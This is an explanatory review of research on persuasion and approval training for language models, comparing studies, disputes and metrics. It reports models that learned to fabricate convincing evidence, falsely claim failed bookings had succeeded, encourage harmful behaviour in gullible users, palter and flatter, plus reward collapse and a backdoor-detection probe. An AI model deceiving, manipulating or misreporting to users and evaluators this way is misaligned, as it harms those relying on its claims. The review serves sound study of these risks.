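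If the true effect of swapping an accurate claim for an inaccurate one is close to zero, participants didn't favor false claims, but they didn't mark them down either. The model would then get the same reward for either kind. Training wouldn't favor false claims in particular, but it would push the model to make more claims of any kind, and once the reliable facts run out, the easiest way to do that is to make something up.

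Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated the effect of combining everything that worked. They used a statistical model to pick out the 500 conversations whose combination of writer, prompt, selection and personal information looked most persuasive. The average effect in these conversations was 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 overall. Among people in them who had disagreed at the start, the effect was 26.1 points. The models made an average of 22.5 claims in each of these conversations, and 30% were inaccurate, against 5.6 claims and 16% overall. That is about seven inaccurate claims per conversation, compared with about one overall.

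These results come from a paid survey. The most persuasive conversations were long and dense, and Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that few people may choose to have them in their own time.

### A trial that changed the writer's weights

In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026) tested a writing model trained on a preference signal. In the study, 835 people in the United States each read ten short texts, each on a different issue, such as whether the penny should stay in circulation. Readers marked their agreement before and after each text.

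Five groups each read texts from a different source. One group read neutral information and another read arguments by GPT-4. The other three read arguments by an 8-billion-parameter Llama model at successive stages: before persuasion training, after supervised training on persuasive arguments, and after further training with preference optimisation. All the texts except the neutral ones were adapted to the reader's profile.

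The training data was a set of arguments that Anthropic published in 2024, with readers' agreement before and after each one. For the last stage of training, Dalmiere and colleagues paired arguments for the same claim when their effects on readers' agreement differed by more than two points. They then trained the model to favour the stronger argument in each pair, using a variant of direct preference optimisation. The usual method keeps rewarding the model for preferring the stronger argument by a wider margin, while this variant aims for a fixed margin.

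| Source of the text | Average change in agreement |
|---|---|
| Neutral text | 0.056 |
| GPT-4 | 0.055 |
| Llama, no persuasion training | 0.103 |
| Llama, supervised persuasion training | 0.178 |
| Llama, supervised training and preference optimisation | 0.185 |

Supervised training improved results by 0.30 standard deviations over the model without it. Preference optimisation added 0.03, which is no detectable gain.

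Although this looks like the reverse of the *Science* result, where imitation failed and the reward signal worked, the trial was too small to rule out a similar proportional gain from preference optimisation. Selection increased the open models' effect by a third in the *Science* experiments. The supervised model's effect here was 0.122 above the neutral text, so a gain of a third would be about 0.04. The interval around the gain from preference optimisation, calculated from the published averages, runs from about −0.05 to +0.06. Dalmiere and colleagues note that they did not test for equivalence.

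The preference stage may also have had little chance to help. It used the same arguments as the supervised stage, so there may have been little left to learn. Its learning rate was at least ten times lower than any tried for supervised persuasion training. Dalmiere and colleagues also chose between settings using a model judge that checked only whether the output was coherent, not how persuasive it was.

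GPT-4's result is a reason for caution about the whole trial. In the *Science* experiments, people who only read a 200-word message by GPT-4o moved 6.1 points. In this trial, GPT-4 had instructions to persuade and knew the reader's profile, but did no better than neutral information. Dalmiere and colleagues also didn't preregister the trial, which they attribute to an oversight. They did not measure accuracy, so the trial gives no evidence on whether preference optimisation reduces it.

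Neither team used policy-gradient training, the method that worries critics most. Fabrication grew under that method in the Old Bailey games, although the receivers there were models rather than people.

### Persuasion without a persuasion reward

Language models are already very persuasive without persuasion training, so it is easy to credit the training with more than it has done. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders over 18,978 text conversations. The humans included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters could choose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win up to £1,000. The AI systems still moved people 4.6 points further.

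The AI systems in these results were commercial models, among them Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, though the results sometimes come up in arguments about persuasion training. Hackenburg and colleagues describe giving the models the information prompt from the earlier work and do not mention a persuasiveness reward. In the *Science* experiments, the information prompt added 2.29 points over the basic prompt, more than three times what selection added on commercial models. The prompt required a few sentences of instructions, while selection required 56,283 conversations.

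The 2026 experiments also tested why the AI systems had an advantage. The AI systems wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the experimenters limited the AI to about 51 words per message and imposed a 92-second delay, its lead over the debaters, who had by then been practising against it, fell from 4.1 points to zero, with an interval of less than two points either way. This supports the idea that much of the persuasive effect comes from volume, although the limits also prevented the AI from using longer messages in other ways, such as answering several objections at once.

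As part of their practice, the debaters could see what the AI would have said at any point in their old conversations. Afterwards they made 54% more checkable claims, but their persuasiveness rose by 1.0 points, which could have been chance. The 54% increase was only 1.6 extra claims per conversation. At 0.30 points per claim, that would add about half a point, too little for the experiment to detect.

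## Whether training on human approval makes wrong answers more convincing

Wen and colleagues trained their models with PPO and had people judge the results. They rewarded answers that a person in a hurry would approve, not persuasiveness itself, but on one of their two tasks every answer came with an argument for it. The study is therefore the closest evidence from human judges on how policy-gradient training affects arguments, although other researchers dispute much of what it claims.

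### Two tasks with known answers

In the reading task, the model picks one of two answers to a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens (some 3,700 words) and argues for it. In the programming task, it writes a Python program, which counts as correct if it passes all of the problem's tests. Each problem has an average of 34 tests.

Both writers were small models with about 7 billion parameters, Llama 2 for the reading task and DeepSeek-Coder for the programming task. Wen and colleagues tried two reward models on the reading task, one task-specific and one general. The task-specific model learned from 8,525 human verdicts on answers and arguments, which Khan and colleagues had collected for their debate experiments. The general model learned from 38,716 comparisons on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors give two models the same prompt and choose the better reply. The programming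 reward was the two-test score described earlier.

Thirty-five evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, judged the reading answers. They could read the passage and had three minutes per answer. Ten engineering and computer-science students judged the programs. They had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. Each task had 250 questions, which the model answered both before and after training. No evaluator saw the same question twice or knew whether an answer came from the model before or after training. On the reading task, Wen and colleagues paid $3 for a correct verdict and $1.50 for a wrong one, so these evaluators had more reason to be careful than most readers of an argument.

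### What the evaluators accepted

| Reward used in training | Change in approval | Evaluators' verdicts that were wrong | Wrong outputs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

People approved of more outputs after training, but hardly any more were correct. Correctness fell by 1.8 points with the general reward, according to *The Policy Cliff* (2025).

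The "24.1%" and "18.3%" in the paper's abstract are the percentage-point increases in the last column, from 41.0 to 65.1 and from 29.6 to 47.9. The relative increase in acceptance of wrong outputs was about 60% in both cases. The column covers only questions that both versions of the model got wrong, so the rise doesn't come from a change in which questions the model failed.

The evaluators' error rate of 58.5% is worse than chance. About half of the models' answers were right, so we can use the consultancy formula from the discussion of debate to compare how often evaluators accepted right and wrong answers. Before the models were trained, evaluators were right 57.1% of the time, so they accepted right answers about 14 percentage points more often than wrong ones. After the models were trained with the task-specific reward, evaluators were right 41.5% of the time, so they accepted wrong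 answers 17 points more often than right ones.

Wen and colleagues checked whether a few gullible evaluators or a drop in effort could explain these figures. Between 71% and 90% of the evaluators, depending on the reward, made more errors on the trained model's outputs. Evaluators on the reading task used their full three minutes with either version of the model. Those on the programming task spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them.

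### How the wrong answers changed

Before training on human approval, the reading model already invented evidence, but evaluators sometimes found it irrelevant or nonsensical. After training, the invented evidence appeared to support the model's answers. One question asked what would follow from redirecting money to open-access journals. The trained model defended the wrong answer with quotations citing large sums of money, and Wen and colleagues classify these quotations as fabricated. An evaluator accepted the answer because the "statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct". Habernal and Gurevych's crowdworker gave a similar reason for preferring the argument about 112,000 deaths.

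The trained model's arguments were also more consistent. In one case, the untrained model began by defending answer A and ended by defending answer B, which revealed the error, while the trained model defended its wrong answer throughout. The trained model's mistakes about cause and effect were subtler too, and evaluators caught fewer of them. Builders of persuasive systems hope training will improve qualities such as consistency and relevance. Here it improved both without making the model better at choosing the right answer, so its wrong answers became more convincing as well.

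After training, the model's programs were harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, and contained fewer of the obvious errors that evaluators look for first. In one example, the trained model's program passed only 26.8% of the official tests, compared with 58.3% for the untrained model's, yet it passed every test the evaluator wrote. The reward explains much of this difference between the official tests and the evaluator's. The model was trained to write programs that pass two simple tests, and evaluators also wrote simple tests, so its programs will often pass theirs. Evaluators therefore accept more wrong programs, even though the model uses nothing like rhetoric to persuade them.

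Wen and colleagues also tried to detect wrong programs with a probe, a small classifier trained on a model's internal activity. A probe had scored 99.3%, where guessing scores 50%, on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code when a trigger appeared. On Wen and colleagues' model, probing did little better than guessing. Developers can't assume that a detector built for planted deception will find errors that approval training has made more convincing.

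### A control trained on correctness

PPO itself might make wrong answers more convincing, whatever the reward. Wen and colleagues tested this by training more models, rewarding them only for correct answers or programs that passed every test. Evaluators then judged answers to 160 of the 250 questions.

Correctness rose, while approval rose slightly or fell. Acceptance of wrong outputs increased much less than under the approval rewards. This is good evidence that the choice of reward matters.

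But the control also has a drawback for anyone who wants a persuasive writer. The correctness reward did not depend on the argument, and it produced more right answers without better arguments for them. On the reading task, the arguments were generally unconvincing, and many evaluators marked themselves unsure, which Wen and colleagues counted as not approving.

A later experiment with a model judge suggests that a little checking against known answers can help. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a model earned reward when an evaluator model gave the desired answer to questions such as whether the solution was correct. Accuracy improved at first, then collapsed during very long training while the reward kept rising. Giving the evaluator the correct answer for 1% of the prompts prevented the collapse.

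### The dispute over the training set-up

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026), Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue that Wen and colleagues did not use a standard training pipeline, as they had claimed. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll had planned to build on the work and began by re-running the reading experiment with the general reward. They reproduced the main pattern, with reward rising during training while correctness fell. But their trained models gave the same letter, A or B depending on the model, about 98% of the time. Even the pre-PPO model that Wen and colleagues had released answered B on 88.5% of questions.

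Chandna and colleagues looked through the code for the cause and found that it cut off each passage after about 480 tokens, a tenth of the average length, so the writer received only the opening. GPT-4o judged that 86% to 88% of the shortened passages didn't contain enough information to answer the question, and in those cases the writer could do little but guess.

During PPO, the reward model received the question, the two answers and the writer's argument but not the passage, so it couldn't tell a real quotation from an invented one. The task-specific reward model had also lacked the passage when it was trained on the human verdicts. A writer that has to guess, trained with a reward model that can reward only plausibility, would produce the near-50% accuracy and increasingly believable invented evidence that Wen and colleagues described.

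The programming experiment had a milder version of the fault. Its code cut roughly a third of the problem descriptions short and limited each program to 384 tokens. That limit could reward dense code, which would help explain why the programs became hard to read. Chandna and colleagues did not re-run this experiment, but they doubt that the cuts account for most of its effect.

They then fixed the reading experiment by giving the writer and the reward model the whole story. They also switched to Llama 3.1 8B, which can read much longer texts, had the writer reason before answering, and rewrote the reward model's instructions. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original set-up it had fallen from about 52% to about 50%. When they went back to cutting the story but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose.

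Chandna and colleagues conclude that much of the misleading behavior may come from an unrealistic set-up, and that the reported effects are "likely significantly inflated". They argue that this study shows little about how strong the incentive to mislead people is when developers train a model properly, though they don't dispute that training on approval creates such an incentive.

Wen and colleagues replied that they had made the judge weak on purpose, because real evaluators who are short of time can't check a long article, and judges in earlier debate experiments hadn't seen the story either. They added that popular training software often cuts texts short, and that many companies can't afford to train on long ones, even if the leading laboratories can. They said they meant the supervision to be flawed but did not mean for the model to deceive people.

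The reply justifies the judge's limits better than the writer's. In three minutes, a person reading at an ordinary pace would get through about a fifth of a passage, so a judge that sees none of it exaggerates a real problem. The judges in the debate experiments did have verified quotations to rely on. But the judge's lack of time is no reason to cut short the passages the writer sees. Chandna and colleagues say the paper never mentions these limits. That is slightly unfair, because its appendix lists the task-specific reward model's inputs, and the passage isn't among them. But few readers would infer from this that the judge couldn't check the arguments, and the list doesn't mention that the writer's passages were cut short.

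Their own experiment also leaves gaps. They repaired one of the three settings and did not repeat the human evaluation. The repair changed several things at once, including new instructions for the reward model to distrust any quotation that software hadn't matched to the story, which a general preference model wouldn't do. The run with the cuts restored contradicts the original finding less clearly than it seems to, because Wen and colleagues mainly claimed that approval rises without a gain in correctness, and accuracy that stays near chance is compatible with that. Only human evaluators could show whether the arguments had become more convincing.

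The control run also complicates the critique, because correctness improved when Wen and colleagues rewarded it directly. If that run used the same shortened passages, the writer must have been able to learn something about which answers were right, perhaps from how the options were worded, so it did not have to rely entirely on guessing.

On balance, the critique succeeds against the claim about standard training, but the human measurements still stand. People accepted more wrong answers from these trained models, and the reading models had learned from a judge that couldn't check what they wrote.

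### How far this applies to argument writing

That condition is unusual in good general-purpose training but normal in persuasion training. Cheng and You's receiver, for example, had no source to check arguments against. The reading experiment's faults therefore make it a better model of training on a persuasiveness score, even though they make it a poor model of ordinary training on human feedback.

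In the repaired version, where the writer and the judge both had the source text, training on a learned score led to more right answers. This fits the earlier worked example, in which real figures in the writer's notes kept invented ones from becoming dominant. The result suggests that teams training persuasive writers should give sources to both the writer and the judge, though the repair changed too many other things to show how much the sources alone would help.

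The parallel is loose in another respect, because the reading model chose which answer to argue for. It could raise its reward by switching to the right answer when the judge was able to recognise it. A writer told to argue for congestion charging cannot switch sides, and a reader who comes to support the charge has not necessarily made a mistake.

The argument can still contain false factual claims, and the reading experiment suggests that training can make invented evidence harder for people to recognise. But Wen and colleagues measured verdicts on whole answers, not how many false claims the evaluators believed, so their results don't show how large that effect would be.

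### Misleading when the writer has the facts

The dispute leaves open whether a writer that knows the truth would also learn to mislead. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained a shop assistant that could always see a full table of product features and prices, though some features were listed as not specified. The customer had to rely on what the assistant said.

They measured how well each customer did as well as how satisfied the customer was. Suppose someone needs a television with 8K resolution and the cheapest one costs $800. Buying that set scores 1. Buying an 8K set for $1,000 scores 0.8, the lowest suitable price divided by the price paid. Buying nothing scores 0, and buying a set without 8K scores −1. (The prices are invented.)

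A larger language model played the customers and compared pairs of conversations as soon as they ended. Liang and colleagues trained a reward model on those comparisons and used it to train Llama 2 7B with PPO. The customers' satisfaction rose steadily while their average score fell below zero, so they would have done better to buy nothing. In one conversation, none of the three televisions had 8K, but the trained assistant claimed that two did. The same pattern appeared when Llama 3 8B recommended restaurants and university courses.

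The assistant had the information it needed to be honest, so this kind of failure can happen even when the writer isn't ignorant. It is enough that the judge approves before finding out whether the claims were true. This is also the case in persuasion experiments, where receivers report their belief straight after reading. After training only on shopping conversations, the model also did worse than the original on general tests, including tests of truthfulness and invented facts.

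The customers in training were simulated, which limits what the result shows about people. But Liang and colleagues also ran a study with human participants, who made better purchases with an assistant trained on ratings given after simulated outcomes than with one trained on immediate ratings.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) examined how this sort of training changes wording. It counted empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering, which means using true statements to give a false impression. After training, more than 80% of responses received the evaluator's top rating, a 48% increase. All four kinds of misleading language became much more common on the shopping task. Paltering matters especially for persuasive writing, because a fact-checker who examines claims one at a time would find them all true.

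### Finding the readers who can be misled

A model usually knows little about paid evaluators, but ordinary users reveal a good deal about themselves. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) examines what a model learns when it can use that information. Micah Carroll, who co-led the study, is also one of the three critics of the reading experiment, so his criticism doesn't come from doubt about the general risk.

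Williams and colleagues started with Llama 3 8B, a model already trained to behave safely, and had language models play its users. In each round, they trained the model to make conversations that earned a strong thumbs-up more likely and those that earned a strong thumbs-down less likely, then used the updated model in the next round.

In one setting, the model tried to book a ticket and failed. The user couldn't see the failure and tended to give poor feedback when the model admitted it, so the model learned to claim that the booking had gone through. In other settings, it learned to agree with extreme political views or to encourage users who wanted to take drugs or commit violence. These behaviors appeared within a few rounds, although the starting model almost never showed most of them. Lyu and colleagues had needed to plant bad habits in the model before training could reinforce them.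 Williams and colleagues suggest that their method detected subtle differences among acceptable replies and then moved the model a little further in the rewarded direction each round.

A later experiment made only some simulated users easy to exploit. In the therapy setting, 2% of users rewarded the model for encouraging harmful behavior, and their profiles suggested that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The other 98% preferred sensible advice. The model learned to encourage harmful behavior in the 2% and to behave well with everyone else.

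The formula for the KL-penalised optimum helps explain why such a small group is enough, though this training method differed in its details. The formula applies to each prompt separately, so when a prompt shows that the user is easily led, the best reply depends on how that user reacts, not on what the other 98% prefer. A smaller group gives the model fewer examples to learn from but doesn't change what the model would eventually learn.

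Persuasion systems such as ToMAP often give the writing model information about the reader. The model could then use sound arguments with sceptical readers and invented evidence with trusting ones. The average accuracy of its texts might still look acceptable, especially if few readers were trusting.

Standard tests missed the problem in Williams and colleagues' models. Scores for flattery and offensive language often barely changed after training, and when only 2% of users were exploitable, the change disappeared. Adding safety data, up to three quarters of the training set, did little to reduce the harm but improved the test scores. Using a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data stopped the false claims about bookings, but the trained model learned to talk users out of booking instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to travel in such weather.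 This tactic is more persuasive than a flat lie, and a filter that looks for false statements would not detect it.

These users were simulated, and Williams and colleagues call one of their settings unrealistic. Running such training on real people would be expensive and ethically hard to justify. Williams and colleagues cited Wen and colleagues' human study as support for their simulations. Carroll later helped write the critique of that study, which therefore removes some of the support for his own results with Williams.

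### Feedback from real users

Companies do train on the reactions of real users, with less dramatic results. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model on a million replies from Meta's chatbot to predict which ones users would mark with a heart emoji. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the reward model's average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the rate of hearts in live use.

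They then trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on this score and on separate rewards for helpfulness and safety. In a live test with at least a million prompts for each version, hearts became 9.7% more common when the score had a low weight and 28% more common when it had a higher one. Users give hearts to about one message in a thousand, so the larger increase is about three extra hearts per 10,000 messages.

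Scores for helpfulness and safety fell, and helpfulness fell further at the higher weight. The tone became more "positive and bubbly". When the team optimized too hard for the heart score, the model began to end its replies with "Bye! Sending Love!", because people often leave a heart as they say goodbye. The team reported no measure of factual accuracy, so the experiment can't show whether errors also became more persuasive.

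*CharacterFlywheel* (2026) reports similar trouble with another chatbot in public use. People tend to skip the thumbs-up when the chatbot asks a clarifying question and give it when they get a final answer, so a model that predicts approval favours long answers over questions. They also give it at the end of conversations, where flattery is common. The team working on the chatbot decided that these predictions were too easy to exploit to be used directly in reinforcement learning, and now uses them only as one of several scores for ranking candidate replies.

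The best-known case in public use also involved flattery. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) recounts that OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 after the model had become so flattering that it was unreliable. The paper also cites work by Sharma and colleagues, who found that human evaluators were more likely to prefer a response that matched a user's beliefs. A model rewarded for persuasiveness usually has to argue against its readers' beliefs, so agreeing with them won't earn the reward. It could still flatter them on other points to make its main claim easier to accept.

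## Whether simulated audiences reward what real audiences would

Few research teams run a chatbot with enough users to learn from, so most use language models as the audience and give each one a persona, a short description of the person it should play. People cost more and respond more slowly, and reinforcement learning requires reactions to text that the latest version of the model has just written. *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) trained a persuader on 64 new conversations at every step, nearly 4,000 by the step that produced its best model. Human partners would have had to be available throughout the run.

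Researchers disagree about how well models can stand in for people. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, cite work by Hewitt and colleagues in which GPT-4's forecasts for 70 survey experiments correlated at 0.85 with the real results. They also cite a paper by Schröder and colleagues titled *Large language models do not simulate human psychology*. Even the 0.85 correlation is only for average effects across whole experiments. A simulated audience used in training must choose between two messages on the same subject, which is harder, and training will magnify any feature that the audience overrates.

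### How a vote becomes a reward

El and Zou asked their writers to sell an electronics product, win votes for a US congressional candidate, and collect likes for a post about a news story. For each message, the writer received a source text (a product description from Amazon, a campaign biography or a news article) and was told to stay faithful to it.

The writer produced two messages from the same source, reasoning privately before each. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, then played 20 audience members with different personas. Each one read both messages, wrote down its thoughts and chose the product it would buy, the candidate it would vote for or the post it would like. El and Zou trained the writer to imitate the message most of the audience chose, along with the reasoning behind it, and discarded the other.

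This is rejection fine-tuning with k = 2. The writer is trained only on the winning message, so an 11–9 vote has the same effect as a unanimous one. The audience sees the messages but not the product description, so it can't tell whether the writer made up a claim.

The personas were unlike typical shoppers or voters. The two examples in El and Zou's paper are film characters: Dorothy from Kansas, who has to get back to her aunt and uncle, and a washed-up British actor from *Galaxy Quest* who hates being typecast.

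A vote doesn't reveal which part of a message appealed to the audience, but the written thoughts might. El and Zou therefore tried a variant, which they call text feedback, that also trains the writer to predict those thoughts:

loss = −ln P(winning message) − λ × (sum over the 20 members of ln P(member's thoughts))

El and Zou set λ to 1. The writer could learn from this what customers care about, or only how GPT-4o-mini writes. They acknowledge the second possibility, since a simulated audience may prefer text that matches its own style.

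### Gains and harms by model

El and Zou trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, on 1,024 sources for each job and tested them on another 1,024. The first table shows how often the simulated audience preferred the trained model's message to the untrained model's. A score of 50% means no improvement.

| Task | Qwen, votes only | Qwen, text feedback | Llama, votes only | Llama, text feedback |
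|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | 50.1% | 50.5% | 56.3% | 55.9% |
| Elections | 52.4% | 53.0% | 54.2% | 54.9% |
| Social media | 55.4% | 57.5% | 52.8% | 52.4% |

GPT-4o then checked the messages for five kinds of harm. The second table gives the share of messages it flagged, with the change relative to the untrained writer in brackets.

| Harm | Writer | Untrained | Votes only | Text feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
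| Misrepresentation, sales | Qwen | 0.91% | 1.43% (+57.1%) | 1.27% (+39.6%) |
| | Llama | 2.28% | 2.41% (+5.7%) | 2.60% (+14.0%) |
| Populism, elections | Qwen | 26.69% | 30.01% (+12.5%) | 29.87% (+11.9%) |
| | Llama | 23.02% | 24.45% (+6.2%) | 24.97% (+8.5%) |
| Disinformation, elections | Qwen | 5.70% | 6.97% (+22.3%) | 7.23% (+26.8%) |
| | Llama | 5.08% | 6.41% (+26.2%) | 6.41% (+26.2%) |
| Unsafe encouragement, social media | Qwen | 1.60% | 1.69% (+5.6%) | 1.86% (+16.3%) |
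| | Llama | 0.98% | 1.24% (+26.5%) | 1.37% (+39.8%) |
| Disinformation, social media | Qwen | 1.66% | 3.97% (+139.2%) | 4.79% (+188.6%) |
| | Llama | 7.78% | 6.64% (−14.7%) | 5.53% (−28.9%) |

The most striking figure, the 188.6% rise in disinformation, is Qwen's increase from about 17 posts in 1,024 to about 49. Under the same reward, Llama's disinformation fell from about 80 posts to 57, still more than Qwen's, even though the audience liked Llama's posts more after training.

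In their abstract, El and Zou pair some of the gains with harms from different training runs. The 6.3% increase in sales came from Llama trained on votes, whose misrepresentation rose by 5.7%, but the 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing paired with it came from Llama trained with text feedback. For elections, the 4.9% gain in vote share came from Llama trained with text feedback, while the 22.3% rise in disinformation and the 12.5% rise in populism came from Qwen trained on votes, whose vote share rose by only 2.4 points. The three social media figures all come from a single run. Their abstract for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, has the same figures and pairings.

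Matching the runs correctly sometimes makes the trade-off look worse, not milder. The Llama writer that gained 4.9 points in elections increased its disinformation by 26.2%, more than the abstract's figure.

A bigger problem is that the gains are reported in percentage points and the harms as relative changes, which makes the harms look larger. The "6.3% increase in sales" means the trained writer's pitch won 56.3% of choices instead of 50%, a relative gain of 12.5%. Misrepresentation in that run rose by 0.13 percentage points. The customers also had to buy one of the two products, so total sales could not have changed.

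### What the harm checks measure

GPT-4o answered one yes-or-no question for each harm, and the questions don't quite match the labels. For disinformation, it looked for numbers or quantitative claims that the source didn't contain. One trained writer put the death toll of a bombing in Quetta at 80, which counts as disinformation because the news article gave it as at least 78. A true figure from outside the source would also count, but an invented quotation without a number would not. The check is a fair measure of unsupported numbers, but not of disinformation in general.

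For misrepresentation, the question was whether a pitch recommended, justified or played down conduct that would count as unfair or deceptive in trade. That isn't the same as asking whether the pitch described the product correctly. El and Zou's example is a watch case that a trained writer called silicone, although the description named no material. (The case may well be silicone, but the writer had no way of knowing.)

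The populism check looked for phrases such as "take back" and "the system is broken". El and Zou treat such language as a harm because it oversimplifies issues, erodes trust in institutions and divides people. That is a political judgement. The check also can't separate a writer's additions from the candidate's own views. In one biography they print, the candidate promises to fight regulation that is crushing small businesses, so the check might also flag a speech that represents those views faithfully.

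El and Zou compared GPT-4o's checks with human labels on 20 messages per harm, half of them harmful, and the two agreed on 16 to 18. This shows that GPT-4o can usually recognise a clear case, but it is little evidence about false alarms when only one message in 50 is harmful. If GPT-4o wrongly flagged 1% of clean posts, more than half of its flags for the untrained Qwen writer would be wrong. These errors would cancel out when comparing writers if the error rate stayed constant, but training could change that rate, for instance by making posts longer or adding more figures.

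### How much of the harm comes from the audience

Several of the harms are too rare to measure well with 1,024 messages. GPT-4o checked each set of messages three times. On two passes, it flagged the same share of sales pitches, 2.54%, for the untrained Llama writer and the one trained with text feedback, so the 14.0% rise in the abstract comes entirely from the other pass.

The margins of error that El and Zou report reflect only the differences between these passes, not the chance variation in which messages a writer produced. A rough calculation that includes this variation, treating messages as independent samples, puts three of the 20 changes outside the usual 95% range of chance. These are Qwen's two rises in social media disinformation and Llama's fall with text feedback. But 18 of the 20 changes are rises, so the smaller ones probably aren't all noise.

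Qwen's rate of invented figures rose more than the votes alone should produce. When an audience picks one of two drafts, its choices can at most double the share of messages with invented figures, because the winner can contain one only if at least one of the drafts did. Perfect imitation of the winners would therefore have raised Qwen's rate from 1.66% to 3.3% at most, but it reached 3.97% with votes only and 4.79% with text feedback. Either the starting rate was low by chance, or fine-tuning made the model less accurate for reasons unrelated to the audience's choices. Training another model on randomly chosen drafts would help separate these explanations, but El and Zou compare their trained models only with the untrained ones and with each other.

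A repeat of the experiment with a second audience supports the first explanation. It replaced the film characters with demographic profiles, such as a 27-year-old man in a city with low education and a low income. The untrained Qwen writer now had a disinformation rate of 2.70%. The writer trained with text feedback again reached 4.79%, which this time was 77% higher than the untrained writer's rate.

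The writers' instructions don't describe the audience, so the untrained writers should have scored about the same in both experiments. The untrained Llama writer's populism rate was 23.0% in one and 20.9% in the other. This 2.1-point difference is larger than the effect of either training method on Llama's populism rate with the first audience.

The change of audience also altered which harms grew. The table shows the average relative change across both models and both methods.

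| Harm | Film characters | Demographic profiles |
|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation, sales | +29.1% | +18.0% |
| Populism, elections | +9.8% | +19.3% |
| Disinformation, elections | +25.4% | 0.0% |
| Unsafe encouragement, social media | +22.1% | −5.7% |
| Disinformation, social media | +71.1% | +9.2% |

The writers' gains were mostly larger with the second audience, so the smaller harms don't mean that training had less effect. El and Zou suggest that some rhetorical moves appeal to a worldview or life experience, which a biography includes but a demographic profile doesn't. Noise could also explain part of the difference. A team testing for harm could reach different conclusions depending on which audience it used, and neither audience is a sample of the public. El and Zou drew each demographic trait at random, with every value equally likely.

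### Staying in character

A model can also drift out of its persona during a conversation. Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning*, describe simulated patients with depression who cheer up after a single exchange, and simulated school pupils who start to reason like postgraduates. They partly attribute this to training from human feedback, which pushes models towards being helpful and cheerful. If a receiver in persuasion training similarly drifts towards agreement, the writer is rewarded for a shift in belief that its arguments didn't cause.

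*Personality-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Persuasive Dialogue with LLM-Driven Simulation*, by Zeng, Legaspi and Ikeda (2026), uses a small model, Mistral 7B, to play a possible donor to Save the Children, the charity in Shi and colleagues' experiments. In one exchange, the persuader asks how much the donor would like to give. The donor asks in reply whether $2 would feel comfortable "for you today", and adds that this could provide a month's emergency food for five children. The donor is now asking the persuader for a donation, but the researchers' software labels the reply as the donor naming an amount.

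Abdulhai and colleagues' remedy is to train the simulated person while the other speaker stays fixed. They use three scores, all judged by another language model:

- the share of replies that fit the persona
- the share of replies that contradict none of the person's earlier replies
- how often the conversation so far and the original persona give the same answers to a set of questions about the person

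With these scores as rewards for PPO, they reduced inconsistency by more than 55%.

They worked on casual conversation, tutoring and counselling. In persuasion, training the receiver for consistency would create a new problem. A receiver that starts out against congestion charging and changes its mind for good reasons will contradict its earlier replies, and if its opinion was part of the persona, it will also fail the other two tests. The training would then discourage justified changes of mind as well as unjustified ones, and the writer would face an audience that no argument can persuade. A receiver can also be perfectly consistent without resembling any real person.

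### Agreement that doesn't last

People sometimes agree to something in conversation and don't follow through. Zeng and colleagues built their system on 1,017 conversations between real people about donating to Save the Children. Some people agreed to donate and then gave nothing, while others donated without having agreed to. Rewarding a model as soon as someone agrees would count the first group as successes.

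Their system estimates the donor's personality after each exchange, as a list of 81 numbers, and uses it to choose among 27 persuasion strategies. It then usually retrieves a sentence that a human persuader wrote, which leaves it less room to invent claims than a model that writes freely. The reward is

0.4 × agreement + 0.4 × donation − 0.2 × change of mind

where small models predict each quantity from the conversation. Suppose each runs from 0 to 1. A donor who agrees and pays in full earns the system 0.8. One who agrees and then backs out earns it 0.2, compared with 0.4 if there were no penalty. An empty promise therefore loses half its value but still beats an honest refusal, which earns nothing.

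Zeng and colleagues tested each version of the system on 240 simulated conversations and report that the penalty reduced retractions and slightly increased donations. Simulated donors have no money to give and no time afterwards to reconsider, so these results show that the system learned to satisfy a prediction of follow-through. They don't show whether real donors would keep more of their promises.

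### Reading a belief that the receiver hasn't stated

Liu and colleagues tried to get closer to what the receiver believes. Their receiver is Qwen3-14B with a hidden profile, which includes one of four reasons for resisting: a firm belief, a threat to the person's identity, dislike of pressure, or mixed feelings. In one scenario, a hospital executive has to persuade the head of critical care to give up a sepsis treatment protocol he helped develop. The executive's reasons are partly administrative, and the head of critical care will resist more at any hint of this.

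After each of the receiver's replies, the system makes a copy of the conversation and adds a yes-or-no question, such as whether the receiver is more open to the proposal than before. It reads the probabilities that the receiver gives to "yes" and "no" as its next word, then deletes the copy, so the question never affects the conversation. Two further questions cover whether the persuader has understood the receiver's worries and whether it is being persuasive. The belief score and the reward for a turn are

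belief = average over the three questions of P(yes) − P(no)

reward for the turn = (belief after − belief before) / 2

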